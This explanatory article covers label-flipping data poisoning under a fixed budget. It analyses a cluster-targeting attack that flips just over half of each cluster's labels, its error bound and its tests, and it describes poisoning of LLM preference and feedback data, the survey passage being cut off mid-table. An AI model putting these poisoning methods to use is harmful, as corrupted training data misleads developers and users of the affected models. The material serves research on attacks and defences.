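# Label-flipping data poisoning under a fixed budget: attacks on clusters and defences that find flipped labels during training

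## What is label flipping under a budget, and who can do it?

Label flipping is an attack on a machine-learning system in which someone changes the recorded answers, or labels, on some of its training examples to wrong ones and leaves the rest of each example unchanged. It is one kind of data poisoning, which means tampering with the data a system learns from. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces poisoning back to 2006, when researchers misled a program that generated signatures for computer worms, and to attacks on spam filters two years later. An attacker can rarely change every label, so researchers usually work with a budget, which is the largest number or share of labels the attacker may flip. For a given budget, the damage depends heavily on which labels the attacker flips.

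A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as images of handwritten digits into the classes 0 to 9. Developers collect a training set, in which every example has a label naming its class, and a learning algorithm adjusts the classifier until its outputs mostly match the labels. Developers then measure the test error, the share of wrong answers on examples they held back from training. The labels are the algorithm's only evidence of the right answers, and *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that deep networks have no built-in way to tell correct labels from incorrect ones.

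The algorithm handles each example as a list of numbers, called its features. An image from MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits widely used in this field, has 784 features, one brightness value per pixel. These numbers place the image at a point in a 784-dimensional feature space, where similar images lie close together. A class can form more than one cluster in this space. For example, some people write a 7 with a crossbar and some without, and the two kinds can form separate clusters with the same label. A classifier can learn one cluster correctly and get the other wrong.

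A label flipper cannot change the inputs, which distinguishes label flipping from related attacks. The spam-filter attackers added new spam messages full of words from ordinary email, so that the filter began to block ordinary email too. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks that make small changes to training images, without changing any labels, to move a network's internal representation of those images towards a chosen target. In a classic backdoor attack, the attacker pastes a small patch (the trigger) onto some training images and relabels them, so that the trained classifier assigns the attacker's chosen class to anything that bears the patch. NIST also uses "label flipping" for newly generated examples with wrong labels. Here it means only changing the labels of examples already in the training set.

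An attacker can flip labels for three purposes. The first is to raise the overall error until the classifier is useless, which NIST calls an availability attack. This is the easiest to notice because accuracy drops, but by then the victim has already paid for the training. The second is to cause errors on one natural group of inputs while the classifier behaves normally elsewhere, which is called a subpopulation attack. For example, if one digit in ten is a 7 and one 7 in ten has a crossbar, a classifier that misread every crossed 7 and nothing else would have a test error of only 1 per cent. The third is to plant a backdoor, which makes the classifier misclassify only inputs that contain a trigger. The attacker must be able to add the trigger to some inputs after deployment, but does not need to edit the training images, because well-chosen flips alone can plant the backdoor.

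The aims overlap in practice. In *Adversarial Poisoning Attacks and Defense for General Multi-Class Models*, Tavallali, Behzadan and colleagues (2021) try to raise the overall error by attacking small clusters one at a time.

### The attacker's problem

The attacker chooses labels, but the damage appears only after the victim has trained on them. That gives the problem two levels, one optimisation inside another:

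$$\max_{\tilde y_1,\dots,\tilde y_N}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f_{\tilde y}(x'_j)\neq y'_j\big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad f_{\tilde y}=A\big(\{(x_i,\tilde y_i)\}_{i=1}^{N}\big),\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\tilde y_i\neq y_i]\le B$$

There are $N$ training examples. Example $i$ has features $x_i$, a true label $y_i$, and a label $\tilde y_i$ after the attack, which for most examples is still the true one. The bracket $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement inside it holds and 0 otherwise, so the last constraint limits the number of flips to the budget $B$. The victim's learning algorithm $A$ searches for the classifier with the lowest error on the labels it receives, and returns $f_{\tilde y}$. The top line measures the error of $f_{\tilde y}$ on $n$ correctly labelled examples $(x'_j, y'_j)$, and the attacker chooses the flips that make this error as large as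 possible.

Published versions differ in detail. Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, treat two classes and exactly $p$ flips, and maximise the average loss (a smoother penalty than a count of mistakes) on a separate validation set. Tavallali and colleagues allow any number of classes and any number of flips up to the budget, and they count errors on the training set itself with its true labels put back. That quantity is a stand-in: the attacker hopes that a model which does badly there will do badly on new data too. (Their printed constraint multiplies the true label by $I_i-1$, where $I_i$ is 1 for a flipped example. It must be a slip for $1-I_i$.)

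Why not simply try every set of flips and keep the worst? Take 1,000 training examples and 50 flips, a budget of 5 per cent. The number of ways to choose which 50 labels to flip is

$$\binom{1000}{50}\approx 9.5\times 10^{84}$$

and each of them needs its own training run before the attacker knows what it achieves. A machine that had trained a billion models every second since the Big Bang would have finished about $4\times10^{26}$. This count also assumes two classes, where a flip can go only one way. With ten classes each flipped example has nine wrong labels to choose from, and the total grows by a factor of $9^{50}$, to about $5\times10^{132}$.

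Tavallali and colleagues cite earlier proofs that finding the most damaging set of flips within a budget is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that always finds the best answer, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Practical attacks therefore approximate. Paudice and colleagues flip one label at a time. At each step they try flipping each remaining example, retrain the model each time, and keep the flip that hurts most. For 1,000 examples and 50 flips, this takes 48,775 training runs, which is feasible for a small model but not for a large one. They ran the attack on samples of only 100 training points. With 20 per cent of the labels flipped, the error of a linear classifier rose by a factor of 2.8 on a breast-cancer dataset, 4.5 on spam and 6.0 on telling the digit 1 from 7. These may not have been the most damaging flips available, so the worst-case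 error could be higher.

### Who writes the labels

In many projects, the inputs and the labels come from different people, so an attacker may be able to change the labels but not the inputs. For example, a company may collect images itself and pay someone else to label them. In *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025) list several settings they consider plausible: crowd workers under one attacker's control, an employee of a data supplier who can edit only the label field, and a compromised annotation tool that stores a different label from the one the worker clicked. They do not document a case of any of these.

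The clearest current example comes from chatbot training. Developers show an annotator a prompt and two candidate answers, the annotator marks the better one, and the developers train the model towards the answers that annotators prefer. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, study an annotator who deliberately marks the worse answer. The annotator can change only the mark, not the prompt or the answers, and they consider this arguably the most realistic way to attack preference data. They base this on how the work is organised rather than on how often such attacks happen, but it seems right for preference data. It would be wrong for malware because, as NIST points out, anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform but antivirus software assigns the label, so a realistic attacker controls the inputs and not the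 labels. Whether label flipping is a realistic threat therefore depends on who assigns the labels.

Kusaka and colleagues also warn that many different sets of flips can produce the same trained model, so an attacker who has found one damaging set can often look for a smaller one with the same effect. The reduction is largest when the dataset has many more examples than the trained part of the model has features. Their theory assumes that the attacker sees the whole dataset and can adjust the annotators' preferences by fractions, which real flips do not allow. Still, the number of flips in a known attack is only an upper limit on the number needed for the same effect, and the minimum may be much lower.

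Ordinary users also supply labels. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) notes that providers periodically retrain chatbots on the public's thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and simulates a malicious voter. The voter asks the model to flip a coin and give either a true statement or a false one, then upvotes the false one whenever it appears. A few hundred of these poisoned interactions, mixed with ordinary feedback, were enough to train models with 7 billion parameters to repeat invented facts in other contexts. This voter has more power than someone who can only flip labels, because he also writes the prompts. The experiment also bypassed any filtering a real provider applies to its feedback.

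Futurism, citing internal documents obtained by the magazine *Inc.*, reported that contractors for the data firm Scale AI flooded a training project for Google with gibberish and incorrect information between March 2023 and April 2024, and that some were still paid for it. Scale AI disputes the account, which describes careless work rather than sabotage, and written text rather than labels. It is relevant to label flipping because, if accurate, it shows that bad annotations could enter a project in batches for months.

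The last route is through a model that produces labels. Developers often have an existing model, called a teacher, label large amounts of data for a new one. Anyone who can corrupt the teacher, or the script that records its outputs, controls the labels the new model is trained on without needing access to any annotators. This risk is inferred from how such pipelines work more than from recorded attacks.

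The routes differ in how much of the dataset an attacker can reach, which matters separately from the budget. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi split the total share of flipped labels into the fraction $k$ of examples whose labels the attacker can reach and the fraction $b$ of those that the attacker may flip. A total of 5 per cent might mean flipping every label within a 5 per cent slice, or one label in ten across half the dataset. In their tests, flipping a small share of a large pool often did more harm than flipping a large share of a small one, presumably because a larger pool contains more examples worth flipping. The most direct comparison used only the digits 0 and 1. If the result holds more widely, an insider at a data supplier is more dangerous than a crowd worker who can flip the same number of labels.

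### What the attacker knows, and the baseline to beat

NIST classifies attackers by how much they know. A white-box attacker knows the training data and the model's design and settings. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing about the system. A gray-box attacker falls in between, for example someone who has similar data but has never seen the model. Paudice and colleagues assume an attacker with complete knowledge. They admit this is unrealistic but argue that it helps find the worst case. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's attacker can read the model's parameters at every training step.

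The attack by Tavallali and colleagues requires no knowledge of the victim's model, only of the data. In their main experiments, they fitted the attacker's clusters on 80 per cent of each dataset, while the victim trained on 20 per cent for three of the four datasets. They report that the attack still raised the error significantly when both sides had the same amount of data.

Attackers also differ in what they know about the defence. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and chooses flips to evade it. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) tests a backdoor attacker who supplies only labels and can flip 1,500 of 50,000 examples, then gives that attacker the defender's scoring code. The paper still treats the result as a lower bound on what an adaptive attacker could do, because this attacker reconsiders which examples to flip but not which labels to give them.

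The least capable attacker flips labels at random. This requires no knowledge or computation, and honest annotators make similar errors by accident, but the attack is weak. If 5 per cent of all labels are flipped at random, a cluster of 20 similar examples will contain one flipped label on average. The chance that it contains eleven or more, enough to outnumber the correct ones, is about one in two billion. With ten classes, the flipped labels also disagree with one another because they are spread over nine wrong classes. Tavallali and colleagues cite an earlier study in which random flips degraded support vector machines, a standard type of two-class classifier, when around 40 per cent of the labels were flipped. NIST likewise warns that simple flipping may need a large share of the data to ruin a model.

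A method for choosing which labels to flip is useful only if it does more damage than random flips at the same budget. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's attack does so in most of their settings, and they report serious harm with 5 per cent of the labels flipped. However, their attacker chooses new flips in every round of training, so the share of examples that are mislabelled at some point can be far higher than 5 per cent. The figure is therefore not directly comparable with a budget for flips made once, before training begins. Tavallali and colleagues add a stronger baseline alongside random flips, which flips the examples about which a trained model is least confident. These lie near the boundary between two classes, where accidental labelling errors also tend to occur.

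## How does flipping just over half a cluster's labels mislead a model about all of it?

Many classifiers divide the feature space into regions and give the same answer for every input in a region. That answer is usually the most common label among the region's training examples, so an attacker can change it for the whole region by flipping just over half of those labels to one wrong class.

Suppose a cluster contains 60 crossed sevens, all correctly labelled. If an attacker relabels 30 of them as ones, the two labels tie. One more flip gives the cluster a flipped majority, meaning its most common label is now the false one, and the classifier classifies all 60 sevens as ones. The attacker has caused 60 errors with 31 flips. With 29 flips, the classifier would still have classified all 60 correctly.

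Flips scattered across a dataset mostly have no effect on such a classifier, because the correct label keeps its majority in almost every cluster. Tavallali and colleagues designed their attack to avoid wasting flips this way. They find the clusters with a small classifier of their own, work out how many flips each cluster needs, and use the budget on one whole cluster at a time.

### The classifier that finds the clusters

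The small classifier is a synthetic reduced nearest neighbour, or SRNN. An ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier stores the whole training set and gives each new input the label of the closest stored example. This takes a lot of memory and requires comparing each input with every stored example. An SRNN stores only $K$ learned points, called centroids, each with one label, and gives an input the label of the closest centroid. The centroids are "synthetic" because training can place them anywhere in the feature space, even where there is no training example.

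Training looks for the positions and labels that produce the fewest mistakes on the training set:

$$\min_{\{(c_j,\hat y_j)\}_{j=1}^{K}}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[y_i\neq \hat y_{j^*(i)}\big],\qquad j^*(i)=\arg\min_{j}\ \lVert x_i-c_j\rVert$$

Centroid $j$ has position $c_j$ and label $\hat y_j$, and $j^*(i)$ is the centroid closest to example $i$. An exact solution is feasible only for tiny datasets, so Tavallali, Tavallali and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Synthetic Reduced Nearest Neighbor*, adapted an approximate method from k-means. K-means is a standard clustering procedure that ignores labels and alternates between assigning each example to its closest centre and moving each centre to the average of its examples.

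Tavallali's 2021 dissertation, *Expectation Maximization Algorithm for Optimization of Piecewise-constant Models and Their Applications*, describes the SRNN version in full. Of the starting points he tried, running k-means separately within each class gave the lowest initial error. With ten classes and 100 centroids, each class starts with ten centroids. Training then alternates between two steps. The assignment step assigns every example to its closest centroid and gives each centroid the most common label among its examples. The attacker later flips enough of those examples' labels to change the centroid's label.

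The centroid step moves one centroid at a time while the others stay where they are. For a given centroid $c_k$, the classifier gets some examples right only if $c_k$ is their closest centroid. Call these $S^{+}$. It gets others right only if some different centroid is closer. Call these $S^{-}$. The position of $c_k$ makes no difference to the rest. Ideally $c_k$ would sit close to everything in $S^{+}$ and far from everything in $S^{-}$, but finding the best position is itself NP-hard, so Tavallali minimises a smoother quantity instead:

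$$c_k(\mu)=\arg\min_{c}\ \sum_{x_i\in S^{+}} d(x_i,c)\;+\sum_{x_i\in S^{-}}\max\big(0,\ \mu\,d_i-d(x_i,c)\big)$$

$d$ is the squared distance, and $d_i$ is the squared distance from example $i$ to its closest other centroid. When $\mu$ is 0, the second sum vanishes and the best position for the centroid is the average of $S^{+}$. As $\mu$ rises towards 1, the second sum pushes the centroid away from the examples it would get wrong. The method tries positions along this path and keeps the one with the fewest mistakes. The training error never rises from one round to the next, and in Tavallali's experiments training settled after about 20 rounds.

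A centroid is a point in the same space as the data, so a centroid trained on images is itself an image. Tavallali printed 100 of them for MNIST. Some centroids for the digit 1 were upright, some slanted, and some had a short line at the base. Those for 0 ranged from a near-perfect circle to a flattened oval. For Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, shoes and bags, he found separate centroids for flat sandals and high-heeled ones, and for bags with and without handles. He judged this by eye and did not measure how well the clusters matched groups a person would recognise. Still, the pictures make it plausible that an attacker who targets a cluster is often targeting a real variety of a class, such as one way of writing a digit.

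### From clusters to flips

The attack has four steps:

1. Train an SRNN on the correctly labelled data and freeze its centroids, so that every example belongs permanently to one cluster.
2. Price each cluster at half its members plus one, which is the number of flips needed to outvote the rest.
3. Buy clusters in order of price, cheapest first, until the next one would exceed the budget.
4. In each cluster bought, choose half the members plus one at random and change their labels to the class that is rarest in that cluster.

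Freezing the centroids makes the problem manageable. The clusters can no longer change, so the attacker can find the effect of any set of flips by counting labels instead of retraining a model. What remains is a choice of clusters. If cluster $j$ has $n_j$ members and a price of $p_j=\lfloor n_j/2\rfloor+1$ (half its members, rounded down, plus one), the attacker solves

$$\max_{I_1,\dots,I_K\in\{0,1\}}\ \sum_{j=1}^{K}p_j I_j\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_{j=1}^{K}p_j I_j\le B$$

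where $I_j$ is 1 if the attacker buys cluster $j$ and 0 if not.

Tavallali and colleagues maximise the number of flips used, treating the number a cluster needs as a measure of the damage it will cause. This works well for pure clusters, in which every example has the same true label, but less well for mixed ones. Suppose a cluster of 100 contains 60 sevens and 40 ones. The SRNN labels it 7, so it already gets the 40 ones wrong. Under the rule above, the attacker relabels 51 members as, say, threes, and the classifier gets all 100 wrong. This adds 60 errors for 51 flips, or about 1.2 per flip. The attacker could instead relabel just 11 of the sevens as ones, giving label 1 a majority of 51 to 49. The classifier would then get the 60 sevens wrong instead of the 40 ones, which adds 20 errors for 11 flips, or about 1.8 per flip. Tavallali and colleagues mention using the second most common label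 as an alternative but do not compare the two approaches.

The attacker must also use the same false label for every flip in a cluster. A pure cluster of 60 crossed sevens contains none of the other nine classes, so all nine are equally rare. If the attacker spread 31 flips evenly over them, each would get three or four labels, and seven would still be by far the most common label, with 29.

The random choice in the last step probably matters too, although Tavallali and colleagues do not explain it. If all the flipped sevens lay on one side of the cluster, a model retrained on them could draw a boundary through the middle and still classify the other side correctly. Random selection mixes the false labels evenly among the true ones, so no such boundary separates them.

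The procedure is fast because the attacker trains one small model, the SRNN, instead of retraining for every candidate flip as Paudice and colleagues do. Training the SRNN takes time proportional to $N\times D\times K$, where $D$ is the number of features. For 10,000 MNIST images and 30 centroids, that is about 235 million basic operations for each pass over the data, which a laptop can do in about a second. Sorting the clusters by how much of the flip budget each would use and changing the labels take almost no time by comparison.

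The attack gains this speed by giving up any guarantee that its flips are close to the most damaging ones. Chubarian, Fan and colleagues provide such a guarantee for label poisoning against k-nearest-neighbour classifiers, in which the $k$ closest training examples vote on each input. Their algorithm comes within $\varepsilon n$ of the best possible attack on $n$ examples, for any margin $\varepsilon$ the attacker chooses, but its running time is $n\cdot 2^{2^{O(d+k/\varepsilon)}}$, where $d$ is the number of features. This grows doubly exponentially with $d$, so the method is impractical for images with 784 features. For attackers who add examples instead of changing labels, *Training-Time Attacks against k-Nearest Neighbors* (2022) proves that finding the best attack is NP-hard, even if the attacker inserts a single point and only the closest neighbour counts.

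### What a budget of 100 flips buys

An invented dataset shows how the prices work. It has 650 examples in six pure clusters, and the attacker may flip 100 labels.

| Examples in the cluster | Flips needed | Errors caused | Errors per flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 151 | 300 | 1.99 |
| 150 | 76 | 150 | 1.97 |
| 80 | 41 | 80 | 1.95 |
| 60 | 31 | 60 | 1.94 |
| 40 | 21 | 40 | 1.90 |
| 20 | 11 | 20 | 1.82 |

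An attacker who starts with the clusters that need the fewest flips takes those of 20, 40 and 60 examples. These take 63 flips and cause 120 errors. The next cluster needs 41 flips, but only 37 are left. The best choice is the clusters of 150 and 40, which need 97 flips and cause 190 errors. If the attacker spread 100 flips evenly, about 15 per cent of the labels in each cluster would be wrong. No majority would change, so a classifier that predicts each cluster's majority label would make no errors.

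Starting with the clusters that need the fewest flips therefore causes less than two-thirds of the possible damage in this example, and it can do much worse. Suppose an attacker has 100 flips and there are only two clusters, one of 10 examples that needs 6 flips and one of 196 that needs 99. Flipping the small cluster first leaves 94 flips, too few for the large one, so the attacker causes 10 errors instead of 196. Repeatedly choosing the cluster that needs the most flips, among those the remaining budget can cover, would have given the best result in both cases, although it does not always do so.

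Tavallali and colleagues note that dynamic programming could solve the selection problem instead. It finds the best choice for every budget from 0 to $B$, adding one cluster at a time, and always reaches the optimum of the problem as they state it. With 30 clusters and a budget of 1,000 flips, it needs about 30,000 simple steps, so speed is no reason to prefer the rule that picks the clusters needing the fewest flips first.

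The last column of the table bears on a larger claim. Tavallali and colleagues conclude that an attacker uses the budget more efficiently by targeting small clusters, which they identify with minority groups in the data. Their own prices imply otherwise. A pure cluster with an even number of members $n$ costs $n/2+1$ flips and causes $n$ errors, so

$$\text{errors}=2\times\text{flips spent}-2\times\text{clusters bought}$$

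Every cluster needs one extra flip to break the tie, which reduces the errors per flip more in small clusters. A cluster of 10 needs 6 flips and yields 10 errors, or 1.67 per flip. Sixteen such clusters take 96 flips and yield 160 errors, while a single cluster of 190 also takes 96 flips and yields 190. Small clusters need fewer flips but yield correspondingly fewer errors, so every cluster yields close to two errors per flip, with slightly fewer for small ones.

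So the case for attacking minority groups has to rest on something other than efficiency. One possible reason is that small clusters take fewer flips. An attacker with 100 flips cannot flip more than half the labels in the cluster of 300 in the table, and one with 15 flips can do so only in the cluster of 20. An attacker can also use small clusters for any flips left over after attacking a larger one.

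The other possibility is stealth, which Tavallali and colleagues also mention. In a dataset of 10,000 examples, attacking a pure cluster of 100 takes 51 flips, about half of one per cent of the labels. If new inputs resemble the training data, the attack adds only one percentage point to the overall error, which the victim might put down to chance. But the increase is this small because the attacker flips so few labels. Flipping 500 labels in the same dataset adds nearly ten points of error whether the clusters are large or small, which is hard to miss. Stealth therefore favours small clusters only when the attacker wants to do limited damage to a particular group, as in a subpopulation attack. In the problem Tavallali and colleagues define, the attacker aims to raise the overall error instead.

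### Why two errors per flip is the limit

Tavallali and colleagues prove that the attack can add at most about two errors for each flip in the budget. This is what their abstract means by increasing the error "up to two times for the same attack budget", not that the error rate doubles. For example, if a classifier makes 300 errors on 10,000 training examples and the attacker flips 500 labels, the bound allows up to 1,000 new errors, which would raise the error rate from 3 per cent to 13 per cent.

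The proof is short. When the centroids are fixed, flips in one cluster have no effect on any other, so the attacker can add up the damage cluster by cluster. Giving a cluster of $n_j$ examples a false label adds at most $n_j$ errors, because there are no more examples in it to get wrong. The price $p_j$ is at least $n_j/2$. Writing $\Delta E_j$ for the errors added in cluster $j$,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{K}\Delta E_j\,I_j\ \le\ \sum_{j=1}^{K}n_j\,I_j\ \le\ 2\sum_{j=1}^{K}p_j\,I_j\ \le\ 2B$$

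The errors here are the model's mistakes on the training examples, judged against their true labels. The error on new inputs should rise by a similar proportion if those inputs are spread across the clusters in the same way as the training examples.

This proof covers only the rule of flipping half plus one, but a similar argument shows that no other choice of flips can do better against fixed centroids. Suppose the most common label in a cluster leads some other label by $g$ examples. Each flip narrows that lead by at most two, by changing an example from the most common label to the other, so the attacker needs at least $g/2$ flips to produce a tie. If the cluster's predicted label then switches to the other label, the number of errors rises by exactly $g$, because the classifier now gets the examples of the originally most common label wrong and those of the other label right. The ratio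 of new errors to flips therefore never exceeds two. In the mixed cluster of sevens and ones, the lead is 20, and 11 flips cause 20 new errors.

The theorem assumes that the centroids are fixed and known to both the attacker and the victim. Few real attacks would meet this condition. The victim normally trains on the poisoned data, so the victim's model forms its own regions, which may not match the attacker's clusters. Suppose the attacker's SRNN has found three clusters of 100 points where the victim's model has a single region of 300. The attacker flips 51 labels in one cluster and expects 100 errors. In the victim's region, the 249 correct labels still outnumber the 51 false ones, so the attack causes no errors.

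The opposite mismatch also causes problems for the attacker. If the attacker sees one cluster of 300 points and the victim's model divides it into three regions of 100, then 151 random flips put about 50 in each region, so each region has roughly even odds of a flipped majority. Half plus one is the fewest flips that can work, and it leaves no margin if the victim's model draws its boundaries differently. A cautious attacker would flip perhaps 60 per cent of a cluster and accept fewer errors per flip. Tavallali and colleagues do not test any such margin.

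Retraining can also push the damage above two errors per flip. An SRNN has a limited number of centroids, and training on poisoned labels could move one of them towards the false labels and leave another cluster without a centroid, causing errors where nobody had flipped a label. Training could also reduce the damage by putting two centroids in the attacked cluster, one with each label. Inputs would then divide between them, and the classifier would get perhaps half the cluster right. The factor of two is a useful guide to the scale of the damage, but it is a proven limit only when the centroids stay still.

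The attack also depends on the victim's model answering by majority. An ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier instead copies the label of the single closest example. If 31 of 60 crossed sevens in a cluster have false labels at random, a new crossed seven has about a 52 per cent chance of landing closest to one of them, so the classifier gets about half the cluster wrong. Scattering the same 31 flips over 600 examples would give each input about a 5 per cent chance of a wrong answer, and the expected number of errors would be the same. Each flip causes about one error wherever the attacker puts it, so concentrating the flips gains nothing. Averaging over more neighbouring labels makes a model more resistant to scattered flips but more vulnerable to a flipped majority.

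### How the attack performed in tests

Tavallali and colleagues tested the attack on four public datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, pendigits (handwritten digits recorded as pen movements) and satimage (patches of satellite images sorted by type of ground). They set the budget at 5 per cent of the training labels in one series of tests and 10 per cent in another. With fixed centroids, those budgets could add at most about 10 and 20 percentage points of error, respectively.

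The victim trained on 20 per cent of the dataset in one split and 80 per cent in the other. The main results use the 20 per cent split for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and pendigits. For satimage they use the 80 per cent split, because every model overfitted on the smaller training set, learning details of its training examples that did not carry over to new ones. The supplement repeats the tests on the other three datasets with the 80 per cent split.

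The researchers compared the cluster attack with random flips and with flips near the boundary between classes. In the near-boundary attack, they changed each flipped example's label to the guiding model's second choice. They ran this attack once with a forest, in which many decision trees vote, and once with AdaBoost, which trains small trees in sequence so that each concentrates on the earlier ones' mistakes. They made these models the same size as the attacker's SRNN so that the cluster attack would not have the advantage of a larger guiding model.

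Then they trained eight kinds of classifier on the poisoned data:

- an SRNN
- k-means, with a label added to each centre afterwards
- CART, a decision tree that splits the data on one feature at a time
- OC1, a decision tree that can split along a slanted line
- a support vector machine that works from each input's distance to a set of k-means centres
- AdaBoost
- ordinary nearest neighbour
- nearest neighbour restricted to a random handful of training examples

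For each dataset and attack, the main charts plot model size against the lowest test error reached by any of the eight classifiers. This favours the defender, because a real victim would not know in advance which classifier would do best on the poisoned data. If the curve for an attack is still high, choosing another of the eight would not have protected the victim. But the curves for two attacks may come from different classifiers, so the gap between them does not show how much more one attack raised any single classifier's error. The lowest error may also understate the damage to classifiers that answer by majority, since the eight include ordinary nearest neighbour, which should misclassify only about one more example per flip.

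Tavallali and colleagues report that on these charts the cluster attack either produced the highest test error by a significant margin or did at least as well as the next best attack. In a few cases another attack also raised the error a good deal, but none of the others did so consistently. The researchers also chart each classifier separately, and report that for the 20 per cent split the cluster attack raised every model's error more than the other attacks did. These results are better evidence than the best-classifier curves because they compare the attacks on the same model.

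Tavallali and colleagues report the results of the attack only as curves, with no error rates in a table or the text, so the ordering of the attacks is clear but the size of the gaps is not. They also do not say how many times they repeated each test, which matters for random flips because their effect varies from run to run. Tavallali's charts of test error for unpoisoned data give a rough sense of scale. Their vertical axes run from 0 to 20 per cent for MNIST and pendigits, from 10 to 25 per cent for satimage and from 10 to 40 per cent for Fashion-MNIST. A rise of 10 percentage points, the most that a 5 per cent budget could achieve against fixed centroids, would be large on any of these charts.

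This ordering is what the arithmetic would lead us to expect. Random flips rarely change a cluster's majority label. Flips near a boundary can move it, but they affect only inputs close to it, where the classifier was already making many of its mistakes. Flipping a cluster's majority affects inputs deep inside a class, which the classifier would otherwise have got right. The tests are therefore good evidence that concentrated flips do more harm than scattered ones, at least for the kinds of classifier that Tavallali and colleagues tried.

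The list of classifiers favours the attack, because each was chosen for either dividing the feature space into regions or working from centroids, as the attacker's own SRNN does. The paper leaves out neural networks because they do neither, yet it concludes that the attack can affect any model. Its tests do not support so wide a claim. A neural network has no fixed regions with one vote each. It might still learn the false label for a cluster in which most labels are false, because that label fits most of the examples there, but it could also memorise the individual labels or draw a more complicated boundary through the cluster. We cannot tell which of these would happen from arithmetic based on frozen centroids.

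The attacker in these tests also knew more than a real one might. It had 80 per cent of each dataset to train its SRNN on, which in most of the main tests was four times the victim's share. Tavallali and colleagues did this to imitate the theorem's assumption that the attacker knows the best centroids. They give no figure for how much weaker the attack became when both sides had the same share. An insider at a data supplier might well hold more data than the customer, but a single crowd worker would see far less and would have to guess at the clusters from a small sample.

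The baselines included no gradient-based attacks, which use the victim's model, or a copy of it, to calculate which changes to the training data would do the most damage. Tavallali and colleagues excluded them because they wanted attacks that work on any classifier, including decision trees, which have no gradient. That is a reasonable way to choose baselines, but it means the cluster attack beat only attacks that do little or nothing to predict how the victim's model will respond.

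The tests also don't show whether the attacker's preference for small clusters helps or hurts the attack. When Tavallali and colleagues tested their defence, they gave the attacker's SRNN 30 centroids in most of the experiments and 60 in others. With 30, an average cluster holds about 3 per cent of the data, so flipping just over half of its labels uses a little under 2 per cent of all labels. A 5 per cent budget therefore covers two or three average clusters, or a larger number of small ones. The attacker always chose the clusters that needed the fewest flips, and the researchers did not compare this with using the same number of flips on a few large clusters.

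## Which groups in a dataset are easiest to damage?

A group is easy to damage when the model can misclassify it without misclassifying much else. Groups of similar size in the same dataset can differ severalfold in how much false data it takes to make a trained model misclassify them, even though mislabelling a majority of any pure cluster of 60 examples takes 31 flips.

Most of the evidence comes from subpopulation attacks, which target one natural group of inputs. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) defined the attack. The paper used networks that are small by today's standards, but later studies of vulnerable groups still build on its framework.

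### How the attacker picks a group

The attacker chooses a filter, a function $F$ that returns 1 for inputs in the group and 0 for everything else. Write $f_D$ for the model the victim would have trained on the clean data $D$, and $f_{D\cup D_p}$ for the one trained with the poisoned data $D_p$ as well. The target damage is the rise in the error rate inside the group:

$$T=\Pr[f_{D\cup D_p}(x)\neq y\mid F(x)=1]-\Pr[f_D(x)\neq y\mid F(x)=1]$$

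The collateral damage $C$ is the same difference for inputs with $F(x)=0$. A good attack has a large $T$ and a small $C$. Jagielski and colleagues measure both on test examples that the attacker has never seen, so a high $T$ means the model has learned something false about the group in general.

The attacker cannot see the victim's training data, but has a separate sample from the same source and can train a similar model on it. The attacker can turn that sample into a filter in two ways. FeatureMatch uses annotations. In census records, for example, the attacker might pick everyone with a particular combination of race, gender and education. For ClusterMatch, which needs no annotations, the attacker trains a neural network on the sample, records the numbers that one of its internal layers computes for each input, compresses them, and runs k-means to divide the inputs into 100 clusters.

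In a test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, clusters built from the network's last layer gave an average target damage of 32.7 percentage points on the five worst-hit groups, compared with 18.7 points for clusters built from raw pixels. Tavallali and colleagues cluster the original features, so an attacker using their method against a neural network might do more damage by clustering the network's internal representation instead.

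### Adding examples instead of flipping labels

Jagielski and colleagues call their basic attack label flipping, but it adds mislabelled examples rather than changing existing labels. The attacker takes examples of the group from the separate sample, gives them all the same wrong label, and adds them to the victim's training set. For a group with $m$ training examples, the attacker adds $\alpha m$ mislabelled ones, so $\alpha=1$ means as many mislabelled examples as original ones.

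An attacker who adds mislabelled examples instead of flipping existing labels needs about twice as many changes to outvote a majority. Outvoting a pure cluster of 60 takes 61 additions instead of 31 flips, because an added example leaves all the correct labels in place. The attack therefore causes about one error per added example, compared with two per flip.

Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *Fragile Giants*, flip existing labels instead and give the conversion. To reach the same ratio of false to true labels in a group of $m$, an attacker needs

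$$\frac{\alpha m}{1+\alpha}$$

flips. For a group of 126 and $\alpha=1$, that is 63 flips in place of 126 additions. The two attacks are still not quite equivalent, because additions double the size of the group in the training data, and a larger group has more influence on the rest of the model.

A dishonest annotator can flip labels, but someone who posts images on the web for a developer to collect can only add examples.

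### What the 2021 tests found

In the best-known result, Jagielski and colleagues added 126 mislabelled images to a CIFAR-10 training set of 25,000, or 0.5 per cent, and raised the error on one group by 74 percentage points. (Their introduction describes this as an error of 74 per cent, but their detailed results show that it is the increase.) They also trained gender classifiers on UTKFace, a set of face photographs, where adding 29 images to a training set of 7,000 raised the error on one group by 50 points.

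Those are the single worst-hit groups. The averages over the five worst-hit ClusterMatch groups show the damage more fully. All damage figures in the table are in percentage points.

| Data and model | Average group size | Target damage, α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 | Collateral damage, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 121 | 16.3 | 32.7 | 48.0 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10, large network | 181 | 29.4 | 61.6 | 62.7 | 1.3 |
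| UTKFace, last layer trained | 48 | 9.4 | 13.2 | 33.5 | 0.3 |
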